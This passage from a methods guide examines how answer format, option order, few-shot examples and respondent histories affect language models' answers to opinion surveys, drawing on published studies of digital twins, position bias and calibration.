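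The answer format can also change which opinion a model expresses. Röttger and colleagues asked two models to write blog posts and other short texts about the 62 Political Compass propositions, again telling them to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched the other way on any proposition. This suggests that multiple choice made agreement more likely, though the free-text prompts also added the blog-post framing.

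More recently, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) found the same dependence on format in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. They described a boy who was afraid of failing maths and a girl who found it too easy, then asked who was bad at maths. Gemma 3 12B chose "undetermined" in multiple choice, strongly disagreed on a five-point scale that it was the boy, and answered "The boy" in free text. Among the three small models tested, changing the format sometimes reversed which of two models appeared more biased.

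*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) also reports notable differences between rating-scale and free-text answers. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) found that even with the format fixed, World Values Survey results depended on whether the model reasoned before answering and whether it always chose the most likely token.

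There is no general correction for this, because studies conflict on the direction of the effect. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which cultural effects grew stronger without fixed options, and another in which answers stayed fairly consistent. A researcher can add "no opinion" to the allowed answers, but should also ask a sample of the questions without constraining the answers and report how often the model declines to answer.

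### What remains after shuffling the options

A valid reply that isn't a disguised refusal may still reflect only the option's letter or position. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They kept the letters in alphabetical order but changed which answer went with each letter. In most cases they tried every possible order, then averaged each answer's probability across those orders.

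In one of their illustrations, the question is whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. With "yes" as option A, the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. With "no" as option A, it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15. After each pair is rescaled to sum to 1, "yes" is 88% likely in the first order and 16% in the second. The average is 52%, so the apparent answer came almost entirely from the model's preference for the letter A.

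Every model, including those tuned to follow instructions, substantially favoured option A. After averaging, the base models gave each option roughly equal probability on every question. The tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to uniform than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but only 6 of its 25 answers were closer to the census than to uniform.

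An even split might be a reasonable reply to census questions, since a model has no sex or recent births to report. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern for open models on the Pew opinion questions. This offers a simpler explanation for Santurkar and colleagues' finding that base models most resembled people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Among income and political groups, those groups' answers were closest to uniform, so a model picking at random would have resembled them too.

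In a further test on base models, the researchers shuffled the letters as well as the positions. The bias towards the letter A was stronger than the bias towards the first option, especially in small models. When they replaced B with I, a common first word in English, small models were biased towards I instead. Using less suggestive letters such as R, S and N weakened the letter bias somewhat, but position bias grew.

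Averaging over option orders removes the order bias from the total but doesn't reveal an underlying opinion, as Gemma 3 1B's seemingly moderate score showed. Researchers should therefore also report how often the answer changes when the options are reordered. These experiments used first-token probabilities and models from 2024 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size for current models or written answers.

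A model can choose an option for its position and still satisfy the schema, so constrained output doesn't prevent position bias. When Ahnert and colleagues reversed or relabelled the options, agreement for the one-choice schema was 0.74 in the largest models, 0.49 in those with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 0.18 in the smallest.

### Examples add a bias of their own

An example chosen only to show the format can still change the answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested a dummy question from Santurkar and colleagues, answered "C". With this example, C was Llama 2 70B's first-token answer about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under a strict instruction. Its written answers were more evenly spread. When the researchers changed the example's answer to "A/B/C", both first-token and written answers shifted towards A and B.

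Shen and colleagues used a real but trivial example question that asks which animal lives in the water and gives the answer "D. Fish". This avoids suggesting a political persona but still shows the model an answer with the letter D. They averaged the differences between three prompt styles, so the effect of the fish question alone remains unknown. A researcher who needs such an example could vary the letter of its answer between runs to see whether the model's answer to the target question changes with it.

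### What current interfaces permit

Researchers can use all of these methods with open-weight models because they control the software. Commercial services are more restrictive. OpenAI's interface returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, according to Ahnert and colleagues, so a permitted reply can be missing from the list. When the limit was five, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had to tell GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to respond with a single letter, because otherwise the five tokens usually included no answer label.

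Schemas are widely available, and OpenAI's *Structured outputs* says that replies will always follow the schema and never contain an invalid option. A model can still refuse. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* explains that the service returns refusals in a separate field, but describes this as a way to detect safety refusals. A model that would have argued both sides in free text may instead fill in "yes" or "no", and nothing in the reply would show that the format forced it to choose.

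Claude models accept schemas too. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes how to request structured outputs, with Claude Opus 4.7 as an example. Developers could previously force a format by requiring the model to call a tool, which is a function whose inputs the developer defines. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 no longer allow this, and Anthropic recommends structured outputs or strict tool use to guarantee the format.

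Anthropic's documentation allows researchers to insert assistant turns in a series of user and assistant messages, and the API merges neighbouring messages from the same role into one. With prefill, the researcher instead writes the start of the reply to the target question, such as "My answer is", and the model continues it. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended this for enforcing formats, but Claude 4.6 and later models don't support it, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Researchers can still give these models completed example turns, but can't repeat an older study on them if it relied on prefill.

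Both Shen and colleagues and Wang, Ma and colleagues tested their format examples only on models without a separate reasoning stage. An example turn usually shows a bare "yes", without the reasoning that a reasoning model would normally produce first, so a researcher using such a model should compare its answers with and without the examples.

### Choosing a method

| Method | When it suits | How failure shows |
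|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Default answers from a model that follows instructions, with refusals left visible | Long openings, two options at once, or statements that the model has no opinion |
| Token probabilities | Base models, and open models that begin with the answer | Little total probability on the permitted replies, or a written answer that names another option |
| Schema | Personas and predictions of real respondents | Every reply looks valid, so failure shows only in a comparison with free text or reordered options |
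| Free text, then classification | Default answers in ordinary use | The classifier disagrees with human labels, or many replies fit no option |
| Example turns | Base models, and studies that need a particular speaker | The answer follows the examples' letter or wording, or changes when their answers change |

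## Choosing whose answers to show

A researcher who decides to use example turns has to take the answers from somewhere. Published studies have used four sources, and the table shows one question and answer from each. (The percentages in the last row are invented.)

| Source | Question in the example | Answer in the example | What the model then has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts, given as an interview | What gender do you identify as? | I identify as "female". | Answer for a person described by a few facts |
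| A real respondent | Should the retirement age rise to 67? | Yes | Predict the same person's next answer |
| An invented persona | Would you say, "Reading books is one of my greatest joys"? | Yes | Answer as a character with that trait |
| A group's answer distribution | How important is it that gun owners take safety courses? | Essential 55%, important 30%, not important 15% | Estimate the group's percentages on another question |

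### Demographic facts as an interview

In the interview format, an interviewer asks for a person's gender and race and the interviewee states them. The interview contains no opinions, so the model has to infer them from these or similar facts. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared this format with two more common ways of assigning a persona. The direct format uses the words "You are a Hispanic woman", and the third-person format is an instruction to think of one. The study also varied how the prompt conveyed gender and race, using a name such as "Ms. Garcia", a plain description or labelled categories. It tested five instruction-tuned open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families.

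In one task, the models wrote self-descriptions in the persona's voice. The researchers counted words that appeared significantly more often for a group than for white or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black personas. In all five models, such words were rarest with the interview format and with names. The format also affected the language of the reply. When an English third-person prompt described a Hispanic persona in plain words, OLMo 2 32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in another language. With the interview format, the share was zero. Llama 3.1 8B's share rose slightly, from 8.3% with the direct format to 12.6% with the interview.

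The survey task used 100 OpinionQA questions and eight groups (men and women from each of four racial groups). Lutz and colleagues measured the distance between the model's answers and the real group's. For OLMo 2 7B, the best of the five models, the interview reduced the average distance from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt stated the facts explicitly, but made no visible difference when the prompt used names. Random answers had a distance of 0.25.

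Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B scored worse than random answers. In 88% of cases, Llama put more than 99.9% of its probability on one option, although that option was often the one most of the group had chosen. The researchers read first-token probabilities and did not vary the order of the options, so the scores may partly reflect the measurement problems described in the previous section.

This interview only restates demographic facts as questions and answers. It is good evidence that the question-and-answer form can reduce stereotyping, but it can't show what effect a long history of someone's opinions would have.

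### A real person's earlier opinions

Demographically similar people often disagree, so demographics only partly predict a person's opinions. In *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) compared pairs of OpinionQA respondents who shared all their recorded demographic traits. Agreement within pairs was only about 0.4 to 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

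The researchers then gave models a person's own opinions. For each of 15 topics, they took 100 respondents, put a fifth of each person's answers (16 at most) in the prompt and asked the model to predict the rest. In some versions they included only the opinions closest in meaning to the target question. The table shows how often two of the models picked the exact answer.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
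|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 53% |
| Demographics and ideology | 47% | 54% |
| Eight most relevant opinions | 52% | 56% |
| Demographics, ideology and up to 16 opinions | 51% | 58% |
| Demographics, ideology and eight most relevant opinions | 54% | 58% |

Past opinions improved results by up to 7 points for GPT-3 and 4 for GPT-4. Choosing the relevant ones helped GPT-3 but made no difference to GPT-4, which may have been able to find them in the longer list. These models are very old, and the prompt presented the opinions as a numbered list of statements about "a person", so the gains may differ when opinions are given as chat turns.

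The gains also varied by topic. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 51% to 63% on guns but only from 51% to 52% on political views, and it fell by one percentage point on automation. The figures for single topics are noisy, but they are a reason not to assume that a given set of past opinions will help with every question.

Adding the opinions sometimes made the prediction worse. Hwang and colleagues looked at 30 cases where GPT-3 was right without the opinions but wrong with them. In about a third, the wording of an opinion overlapped with one of the answer options. One respondent had said that the phrase "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well. When GPT-3 predicted the same respondent's answer about a different phrase, it chose "does not describe me well", apparently because the words matched.

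### Hundreds of answers from one person

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) used far longer histories. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three rounds and repeated 88 of the questions in a fourth. They put each person's answers to the other questions in a prompt and had GPT-4.1 mini predict the answers to those 88. Researchers call a model used this way a digital twin of the person.

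The twins' average accuracy was 71.7%. The participants matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.7%, so the twins reached 87.7% of human consistency. That figure is high partly because the measure gives partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 83%. Random answers score 59.2%, so the twins covered only about 56% of the distance from random answers to human consistency.

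The twins' answers also had a political lean. About 45% of the participants supported increased deportations, but 74.1% of the twins opposed them. The histories included each person's party and ideology, but more than half of the 500 questions came from personality tests. Even a long history may contain little that is relevant to the target question.

To find out how much the history contributed, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They compared prompts containing the full history, 14 demographic facts, or nothing about the person.

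| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer history | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full history was no more accurate than the demographic facts, as the difference of 0.002 was not statistically significant. Its correlation was higher, though still weak at 0.197. Correlation here measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers.

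### Why low error can hide a failure to predict individuals

A model can have high accuracy but low correlation because most people answer close to the average. Suppose five people answer 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that predicts 4 for everyone is off by one point for two people and right for the other three. Its average error is 0.4 points on a scale four points wide, so its accuracy is 90%, even though its predictions don't show who answered higher or lower.

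Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues found this pattern with real data in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026). They gave models the social-media posts of 125 people and asked for each person's answers to a 60-item personality questionnaire. When GPT-4 answered one item at a time, its average error on openness was 0.50 points on a five-point scale. Drawing scores at random from a large reference population gave an error of 0.68, so GPT-4 appeared to have picked up some information from the posts.

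But Gemma and Llama 3.1 had an error of only 0.47 when they saw no posts. GPT-4's error was also much lower for the most open quarter of people (about 0.2) than for the least open (1.1). The researchers concluded that low average error does not establish personalisation. Because they used posts and old models, their exact figures are weak evidence about current models given answer histories, but their objection applies to any study that reports only average error.

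Results can be better when the history and the target questions come from the same survey. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 members of a long-running German household panel and tested them on 183 held-out questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, with Gemma 4. The best average correlation was 0.590, with Qwen 3, three times what Peng and colleagues found, perhaps partly because Peng and colleagues used entirely new studies, while a panel survey is likely to have related questions in both the history and the held-out set.

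### What a simpler method can predict

If two questions are related, it may be possible to predict a person's answer to one from their answer to the other without understanding the person. Someone who agrees that automated cars would be useful will probably agree that they would be helpful. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, tested how well this kind of similarity alone could predict answers. Their baseline turned every possible answer into a sentence such as "I think that automated cars would be useful, which I agree with". For a new question, it chose the answer whose sentence was closest in meaning to the sentence for one of the person's earlier answers.

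They compared the baseline with Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small on two surveys of about twenty questions each. In a public survey on automated cars, all three models beat the baseline whether they saw 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's answers. In an unpublished survey on light electric vehicles, none beat it with 20% of the answers, or about four. Gemini and GPT beat it with 50%, and only Gemini beat it with 80%.

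The models may have done better on the public survey because their training included its data or similar studies. This is a guess, because the surveys also differed in topic. The result matters for few-shot prompts because they also typically contain about four answers. With so few, even a current model may do little more than match similar wording.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares simulated respondents with the most common answer to each question, the usual answer of people with the same demographics, and a statistical model fitted to those demographics. A history of opinions is worth including in the prompt only if the model beats these too. Even then, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026), predicting held-out answers does not establish that twins can replace people in a later analysis. They can do so only if the information about each person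 is strong and stable enough.

### Whether to rewrite the history

A researcher can leave the answers as they are or have a model summarise them first. The evidence is mixed. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that, with all the available answers, the raw history laid out as a dialogue gave higher accuracy than a narrative summary for all three of their models. Accuracy kept rising with more answers, but the last quarter added little. Toubia and colleagues got 68.0% with a summary and 71.7% with the full text.

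Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, got the opposite result with a more structured summary. They had a model sort each history into the person's background, way of making decisions, and preferences. For 100 people from Toubia and colleagues' data, this raised accuracy over the raw text by 1.27 points with GPT-5.4 nano and 1.19 with GPT-5.4 mini. Most of the gain came from the preferences section and showed up in questions about buying products. When they gave each of the 17 tasks equal weight, only the overall gain for GPT-5.4 mini remained significant.

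Another attempt to build personas from the same data, *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), tested them only on pricing. So there is little reason yet to expect rewriting the history to help with political questions. The summary also introduces another model's interpretation of the person, and Kinzinger and Hartmann cite earlier work in which bias grew as researchers added more model-written persona text. For opinion studies, the person's actual answers seem safer.

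### Choosing examples that bring out a persona

A researcher who invents a persona decides what it believes, so there is no need to collect a real person's answers. The hard part is choosing which of the persona's beliefs to show. *PICLe* (Choi and Li, 2024) proposed a rule that favours examples typical of the persona but not of the model.

They used a collection of 99 personas, each with 1,000 statements that it would agree or disagree with. For each persona, they set aside 700 statements as possible examples and trained a copy of the model on them. They then scored each statement $x$ by how much more likely it was under the trained copy than under the original model:

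$$\delta(x) = \log p_{\text{persona}}(x) - \log p_{\text{original}}(x)$$

The three statements with the highest scores became the examples, each with the persona's answer. In an invented example, a short statement about liking books has a log probability of −20 under the original model and −17 under the copy, while a long one about discussing poets' lives has −70 and −58. The scores are the differences, 3 and 12, so the rule picks the long statement even though both models give it a lower probability than the short one. In practice, the rule tended to pick long, descriptive statements. This may be partly because the score is summed over every token, so the difference can grow larger in longer texts.

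On Llama 2 7B, the model's answers matched the persona's 65.5% of the time without examples and 88.1% with three examples chosen by the rule. Just telling the model to adopt the named persona lowered the figure to 53.9%, and adding a one-sentence description raised it to 74.9%. Three examples picked at random gave 79.7%, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement from 65.5% to 88.1% came from having any examples at all.

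Choi and Li also tried using only statements that the persona agreed with. Examples chosen at random then gave 91.5%, and examples chosen by the rule gave 93.1%. Knowing which statements fit the persona evidently helped more than the scoring. All the example answers were "yes", but the correct answer for half of the test statements was "no", so the model was not just repeating the answer it had seen.

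The method is suited to testing whether a model can adopt a persona. It imitates real people poorly because it uses the most characteristic statements, and most people's views are less consistent than those statements suggest. A conservative persona built this way would probably hold the standard conservative view on everything. Its answers would also depend on what whoever wrote the statements thought a conservative believes.

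### A group's percentages

A single speaker can't represent a group whose members disagree. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore showed models how a whole group had answered. For each target question, the prompt gave the group's real percentages on the five most similar questions. It also named the group, such as Democrats, and asked for the group's answers to the target question. The paper compared this with prompts that named the group but gave no percentages.

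GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the form of its reply. The researchers scored each form by adding up the absolute differences between the model's percentages and the real ones and halving the total, so 0 is a perfect match. When GPT-4 wrote out the percentages, its average score over both kinds of prompt was 0.229. When it wrote a string of 30 answers as if sampling from the group, it scored 0.278, and its first-token probabilities scored 0.550. Assigning every option an equal share would have scored 0.363. A model may be able to describe a group's opinions fairly well but not reproduce them by answering one question at a time.

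Showing a model a group's real answer percentages doesn't always work better than naming the group. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared both approaches on eight models with questions from the World Values Survey. They used the same match score as Santurkar and colleagues, where 1 is a perfect match. The table shows the results for two countries with English prompts.

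| Prompt | China, eight-model average | China, GPT-5 | Germany, eight-model average | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| Country named | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Country named, with five real distributions | 0.860 | 0.900 | 0.858 | 0.898 |

For China, adding the real distributions improved the average match further, by about as much as naming the country had. For Germany, they did not help, and GPT-5 did slightly worse with them. A strong model may already predict Germans' answers well, in which case five loosely related questions add little and may make its predictions less accurate.

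A model that replies with a group's percentages is estimating how other people answer. Researchers shouldn't report that estimate, accurate or not, as the model's own opinion.

### Matching the source to the aim

The best source for predicting how a particular person would answer is that person's own answers to related questions. The researcher should compare these predictions with ones based on demographics alone and with a simple similarity baseline, and report correlation across people as well as average error. Giving the model a different person's history is also a useful check, because if accuracy hardly changes, the model wasn't using what was specific to the original person.

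A consistent set of invented answers works well for an assigned persona, and a rule for selecting the answers can make the persona clearer. If the persona is meant to resemble an actual voter, it is better to use the answers of a real respondent with the right background, including any that contradict each other.

A study that measures a model's lean relative to a population needs real answers from many members of that population. Group percentages are suited to testing how well the model can estimate public opinion. Demographic interviews are useful when a researcher has no opinions to show, as long as nobody treats the result as a known individual's views.

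None of these sources suits a study of the model's default answer, because each represents a speaker other than the model answering without a persona. The model's own earlier answers are another possible source, but they raise separate problems, which a later section covers.

### Why a balanced set is not neutral

Balancing the examples, with one left-wing answer for every right-wing one, does not solve the problem, because a balanced set suggests a moderate speaker. Suppose a left-wing speaker gives the left-wing answer to any question with probability 0.9, a right-wing speaker with probability 0.1 and a moderate with probability 0.5. The probability of a left-wing answer followed by a right-wing one is then $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ for either partisan and $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ for the moderate.

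On the Bayesian account, one balanced pair therefore favours the moderate over each partisan by nearly 3 to 1, and two pairs by nearly 8 to 1, so adding pairs makes the set less neutral. If the model's default answers lean left, balanced pairs could move them towards the centre, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model has no lean.

Balance also depends on who is judging. Support for public health insurance may count as left-wing in the United States but as an ordinary conservative position in much of Europe. Even if everyone agreed on the labels, an answer on abortion might reveal far more about a speaker's politics than one on road tolls, so a set with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing answers could still be unbalanced.

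Random answers don't help much, because they describe someone with no consistent views and a short set of them may lean one way by chance. If every example answer is "no opinion", the model is likely to learn to decline to answer.

Some researchers tell the model to ignore the answers in the examples. One prompt in *Speak vs. Know* (2026) demonstrates the format with five questions and a random group's answer percentages, then adds, "Do not follow the distribution expressed in the examples". The examples may still affect the model's answer, and the only way to find out is to change the percentages and see whether the answer changes too.

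To measure a model's default answer, it is better to leave opinions out of the examples. If the model can't keep to the format without examples, non-political ones like the fish question from Shen and colleagues are a reasonable substitute.

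## How many examples to use, where to put them and in what order

Including more answered examples usually makes the model keep to the answer format more reliably and gives it a more definite persona. But it can push the answers further from the model's default answers and distract the model from the target question, and the longer prompt costs more to run.

Nearly all the evidence on the number, position and order of examples comes from tasks with correct answers, such as classifying film reviews or solving maths problems. Opinion questions have no correct answers, so a finding that accuracy peaks at ten examples isn't a reason to use ten when probing opinions. Evidence that a model's answers are unstable is easier to apply to opinions. If moving the same examples to another part of the prompt changes a model's answer to a factual question, it can probably change its answer to a political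 one too.

Even on questions with an answer key, a prompt may raise a model's score only by improving the format of its answers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, tested prompts that a language model had rewritten after studying failed attempts. The rewritten prompts raised the score of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, on maths problems, mainly because Gemma got better at putting its answer in the required box. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers had another model extract the final answers from badly formatted replies.

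### How quickly the gains level off

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, measured accuracy after every added example, from one to twenty. They drew twenty examples at random, tried them in twenty random orders, and repeated this with five different draws. On average, across eight models and eight datasets, most of the improvement came within the first eight examples.

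Within a single order, however, accuracy kept rising and falling up to the twentieth example, and the best result could come at any point. As with the persona curves, the smooth average is a poor guide to any one sequence. The models were also old and had at most 13 billion parameters.

Schoch and Ji also found that one example could be much better or much worse than none, depending on which one they picked. A likely reason is that a single example shows the model only one of the permitted replies. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested this by changing the label of a lone example. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"), and they compared the mix of labels it predicted with the true mix. Without examples, 26% of Llama 3.2 3B's predictions would have had to change to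 match the true mix; after a single "neutral" example, 61% would have.

Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, did badly on the same task with up to five examples, but with fifteen it was nearly as good as the best model tested. Llama 3.1 8B did best with one example on all three datasets, while Gemma 2 9B needed ten or fifteen. No single number seems to suit every model, even among models of similar size. For yes/no opinion questions, one example is probably the riskiest choice, because it shows one reply without indicating that the other is allowed.

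### When more examples make things worse

Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, tried many more examples, up to 160. They asked seven models whether each software requirement described what a program does or a quality such as speed or security. For each requirement, they picked the examples whose distinctive words overlapped most with its own.

On the larger of the two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with roughly 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, and Mistral 7B kept improving. Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start. With more than about 20 examples on the smaller dataset, it either labelled every requirement functional or seemed to answer at random.

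In a version of the task with more categories, the researchers relabelled the data to fit a newer industry standard. All seven models then performed best with fewer examples than before, perhaps because the new labels were closer to what they had learned in training. Models have already learned what "yes" and "no" mean, so a yes/no survey probably needs only a few examples to establish the format. Further examples mostly give the model information about the speaker.

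Added examples could do harm because they are bad examples or because they make the prompt long. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues gave the model each maths problem together with a reworded version of the same problem and its solution, which is about as helpful as an example can be. Accuracy rose well above that of a prompt without examples. The researchers then lengthened the prompt by repeating this example. Accuracy rose further at first, but eventually fell below the level without examples. Adding unrelated examples instead of repeats had the same effect.

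The repeated example contained no errors or irrelevant material, so its quality can't explain the decline. But a prompt with many copies of the same text is unusual, and the repetition itself may have caused some of the decline.

Another of their tests used more natural prompts. Ministral 3 8B, an open model from Mistral, solved 87.5% of the problems without examples and 68.1% with three worked solutions in a prompt of about 3,900 tokens. Three longer solutions took the prompt to about 11,100 tokens and lowered the score to 26.5%. With only one of the long solutions, the prompt was about 3,800 tokens and the score was 68.5%. The three shorter solutions raised Gemma 4's score, however, from 67.7% to 77.9%.

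Opinion examples are much shorter than worked maths solutions. At 40 tokens per question and answer, 60 examples take up 2,400 tokens, and it would take nearly 280 to reach 11,100 tokens. Length alone therefore matters less for most opinion studies, at least until they use hundreds of examples.

In the maths test, 64.3% of Ministral's replies to the prompt with the three long solutions gave the answer to one of the example problems instead of the target problem, compared with about 15% for the shorter prompts. This failure would be harder to notice in a survey, because a "no" could be the answer to any question in the prompt, while a wrong number is easy to trace back to an example. A researcher can check for it by replacing the target question with its opposite, such as "should the retirement age stay at 65?" instead of "should it rise to 67?". If the model gives the same reply to both,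 it may not be answering the target question.

### Where the examples go

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved a block of five examples, always in the same order, between four positions: the start and end of the system prompt, and the start and end of the user's message. In the last position, the examples came after the question the model had to answer. They tested ten open models from the Qwen, Llama 3, Mistral and Cohere families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

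Examples at the start of the prompt generally gave the most accurate and stable answers, with gains of up to 6 percentage points. Moving the examples from the start to the end of the user's message changed more than 30% of the predictions on question-answering tasks but did not make them more accurate. Larger models were usually less sensitive to position. When the examples moved from the user's message to the start of the system prompt, fewer than 10% of Llama 3 70B's predictions changed on one sentence-comparison task, compared with more than 20% for the 3B version.

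No position was best for every model and task. Putting the examples at the end helped Llama 3 70B a lot on school maths problems and Qwen 72B slightly on science questions.

The changed predictions matter more for opinion research than the accuracy gains do. Suppose moving the examples turns 15% of a model's answers from "yes" to "no" and another 15% from "no" to "yes". Its average lean stays the same, yet 30% of the individual answers are different. A researcher asking factual questions could see which version was right more often, but opinion questions have no answer key, so the only way to detect the change is to compare the two versions question by question.

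### Separate chat turns or one block of text

Cobbina and Zhou did not test examples laid out as separate chat turns, which researchers have used for chat models since at least 2023. In *CLEVA*, a platform for testing Chinese language models, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put the instruction in the system prompt and gave each of five examples its own pair of turns. They relied on an earlier finding that chatbots need a different layout from base models. For base models, they joined everything into one text.

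In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared the two layouts directly. They gave four small models 2,365 multiple-choice science questions with the same two solved examples, either written into the prompt before the question or laid out as earlier chat turns. The table shows average accuracy over four wordings of the instruction.

| Model | No examples | Two examples, one block | Two examples, chat turns |
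|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88% | 67% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 68% | 54% | 73% |
| Falcon3 3B | 86% | 88% | 88% |

For three of the four models, the examples hurt when presented as a block but helped when presented as chat turns. The chat layout also made the instruction's wording matter less. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy ranged from 36.6% to 78.2% across wordings with the block, but only from 89.3% to 89.5% with chat turns. Layout and wording both had little effect on Falcon3 3B.

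Adding the block of examples could even change which of two models scored higher. In the main experiment, which also varied the order of the answer options, Llama 3.2 3B beat Qwen2 1.5B by 3.8 points without examples but trailed it by 16.6 points with two examples in a block. Averaging the two results puts Qwen2 ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals among 270 comparisons on four benchmarks, most of them involving Llama 3.2 3B. A study that ranks chat models by how far left they lean should therefore report its results with and without examples separately.

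These are very small models, and larger ones may handle a block better. Still, chat turns look like the safer default for getting a chat model to keep to a format. They may have a drawback for opinion questions, because they present the example answers as the assistant's own earlier replies. A block in the user's message can instead introduce them as somebody else's. That could weaken the persona effect, but the science questions can't test whether it does.

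### How the order changes the answer

Two biases first described in GPT-3 explain much of why order matters. Majority-label bias is the tendency to repeat the most common answer in the examples, and recency bias is the tendency to repeat the answers nearest the end. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found both when GPT-3 labelled film reviews as positive or negative after four examples.

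With a small version of GPT-3, reordering one set of four examples could change accuracy from 54%, which is close to guessing, to 93%. After three positive examples and a final negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative, so in that case the most recent example had more influence than the majority.

Suppose, for illustration, that a respondent has answered ten questions, six with "yes" and four with "no", and that a model given these answers as examples ignores the questions and repeats an earlier answer. If each example counts 0.8 times as much as the one after it, the last example has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.8, the one before that 0.64, and so on. The model's probability of "yes" is the total weight of the "yes" examples divided by the total weight of all ten.

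| Order of the ten answers | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Any order, if all examples counted equally | 60% |
| yes, yes, yes, no, yes, yes, yes, no, no, no | 39% |
| no, no, no, yes, yes, yes, no, yes, yes, yes | 77% |

The second and third rows contain the same answers in reverse order, but one prompt makes "no" more likely and the other makes "yes" much more likely. A researcher who ran only one of them could easily mistake the effect of the order for the respondent's politics.

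Order effects also occur in models newer than GPT-3. *Order Matters* (2025) cites later studies in which the order of the examples mattered about as much as the choice of examples. *SMMILE* (2025) reports recency bias in models that answer medical questions about images. The full run described later measures how much the last example matters in a political questionnaire.

The two biases need different treatment in an opinion study. The order in which a researcher lists a respondent's answers normally gives no information about the respondent, so any effect it has is an artifact of the prompt. Researchers can deal with this effect reasonably well by shuffling the examples, averaging the results and reporting how much they vary.

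A majority of one answer is harder to handle because a respondent who mostly says "no" may really hold those views. Dropping some "no" answers to get an even split would remove the bias but also misrepresent the person. A researcher who writes the questions would do better to word them so that the same political view sometimes requires "yes" and sometimes "no". With an existing survey, reversing a question means assuming that the respondent would also have reversed the answer, which people don't always do.

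Zhao and colleagues also proposed a way to measure the combined bias. They kept the examples but replaced the target text with something empty, such as "N/A". A model with no bias should then consider both labels equally likely, but after one pair of examples GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. To correct for this, they divided each answer's probability on the real question by its probability on the empty one, which amounts to

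$$p_{\text{corrected}}(i) = \frac{p(i)/p_{\text{empty}}(i)}{\sum_j p(j)/p_{\text{empty}}(j)}$$

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 on the empty question and 0.40 on the real one. The ratios are $0.40/0.30=1.33$ for "yes" and $0.60/0.70=0.86$ for "no", so the corrected probability of "yes" is 61%, which changes the answer from "no" to "yes".

The correction raised accuracy considerably on tasks with known answers, but it is risky for opinions. If the model leans towards "no" on an empty question because it has inferred a speaker who rejects most proposals, dividing out that lean removes part of the persona. The empty question is still a quick test for order effects. If the model's answer to it changes when the researcher only reorders the examples, the researcher needs to average results over different orders.

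### What a long set costs

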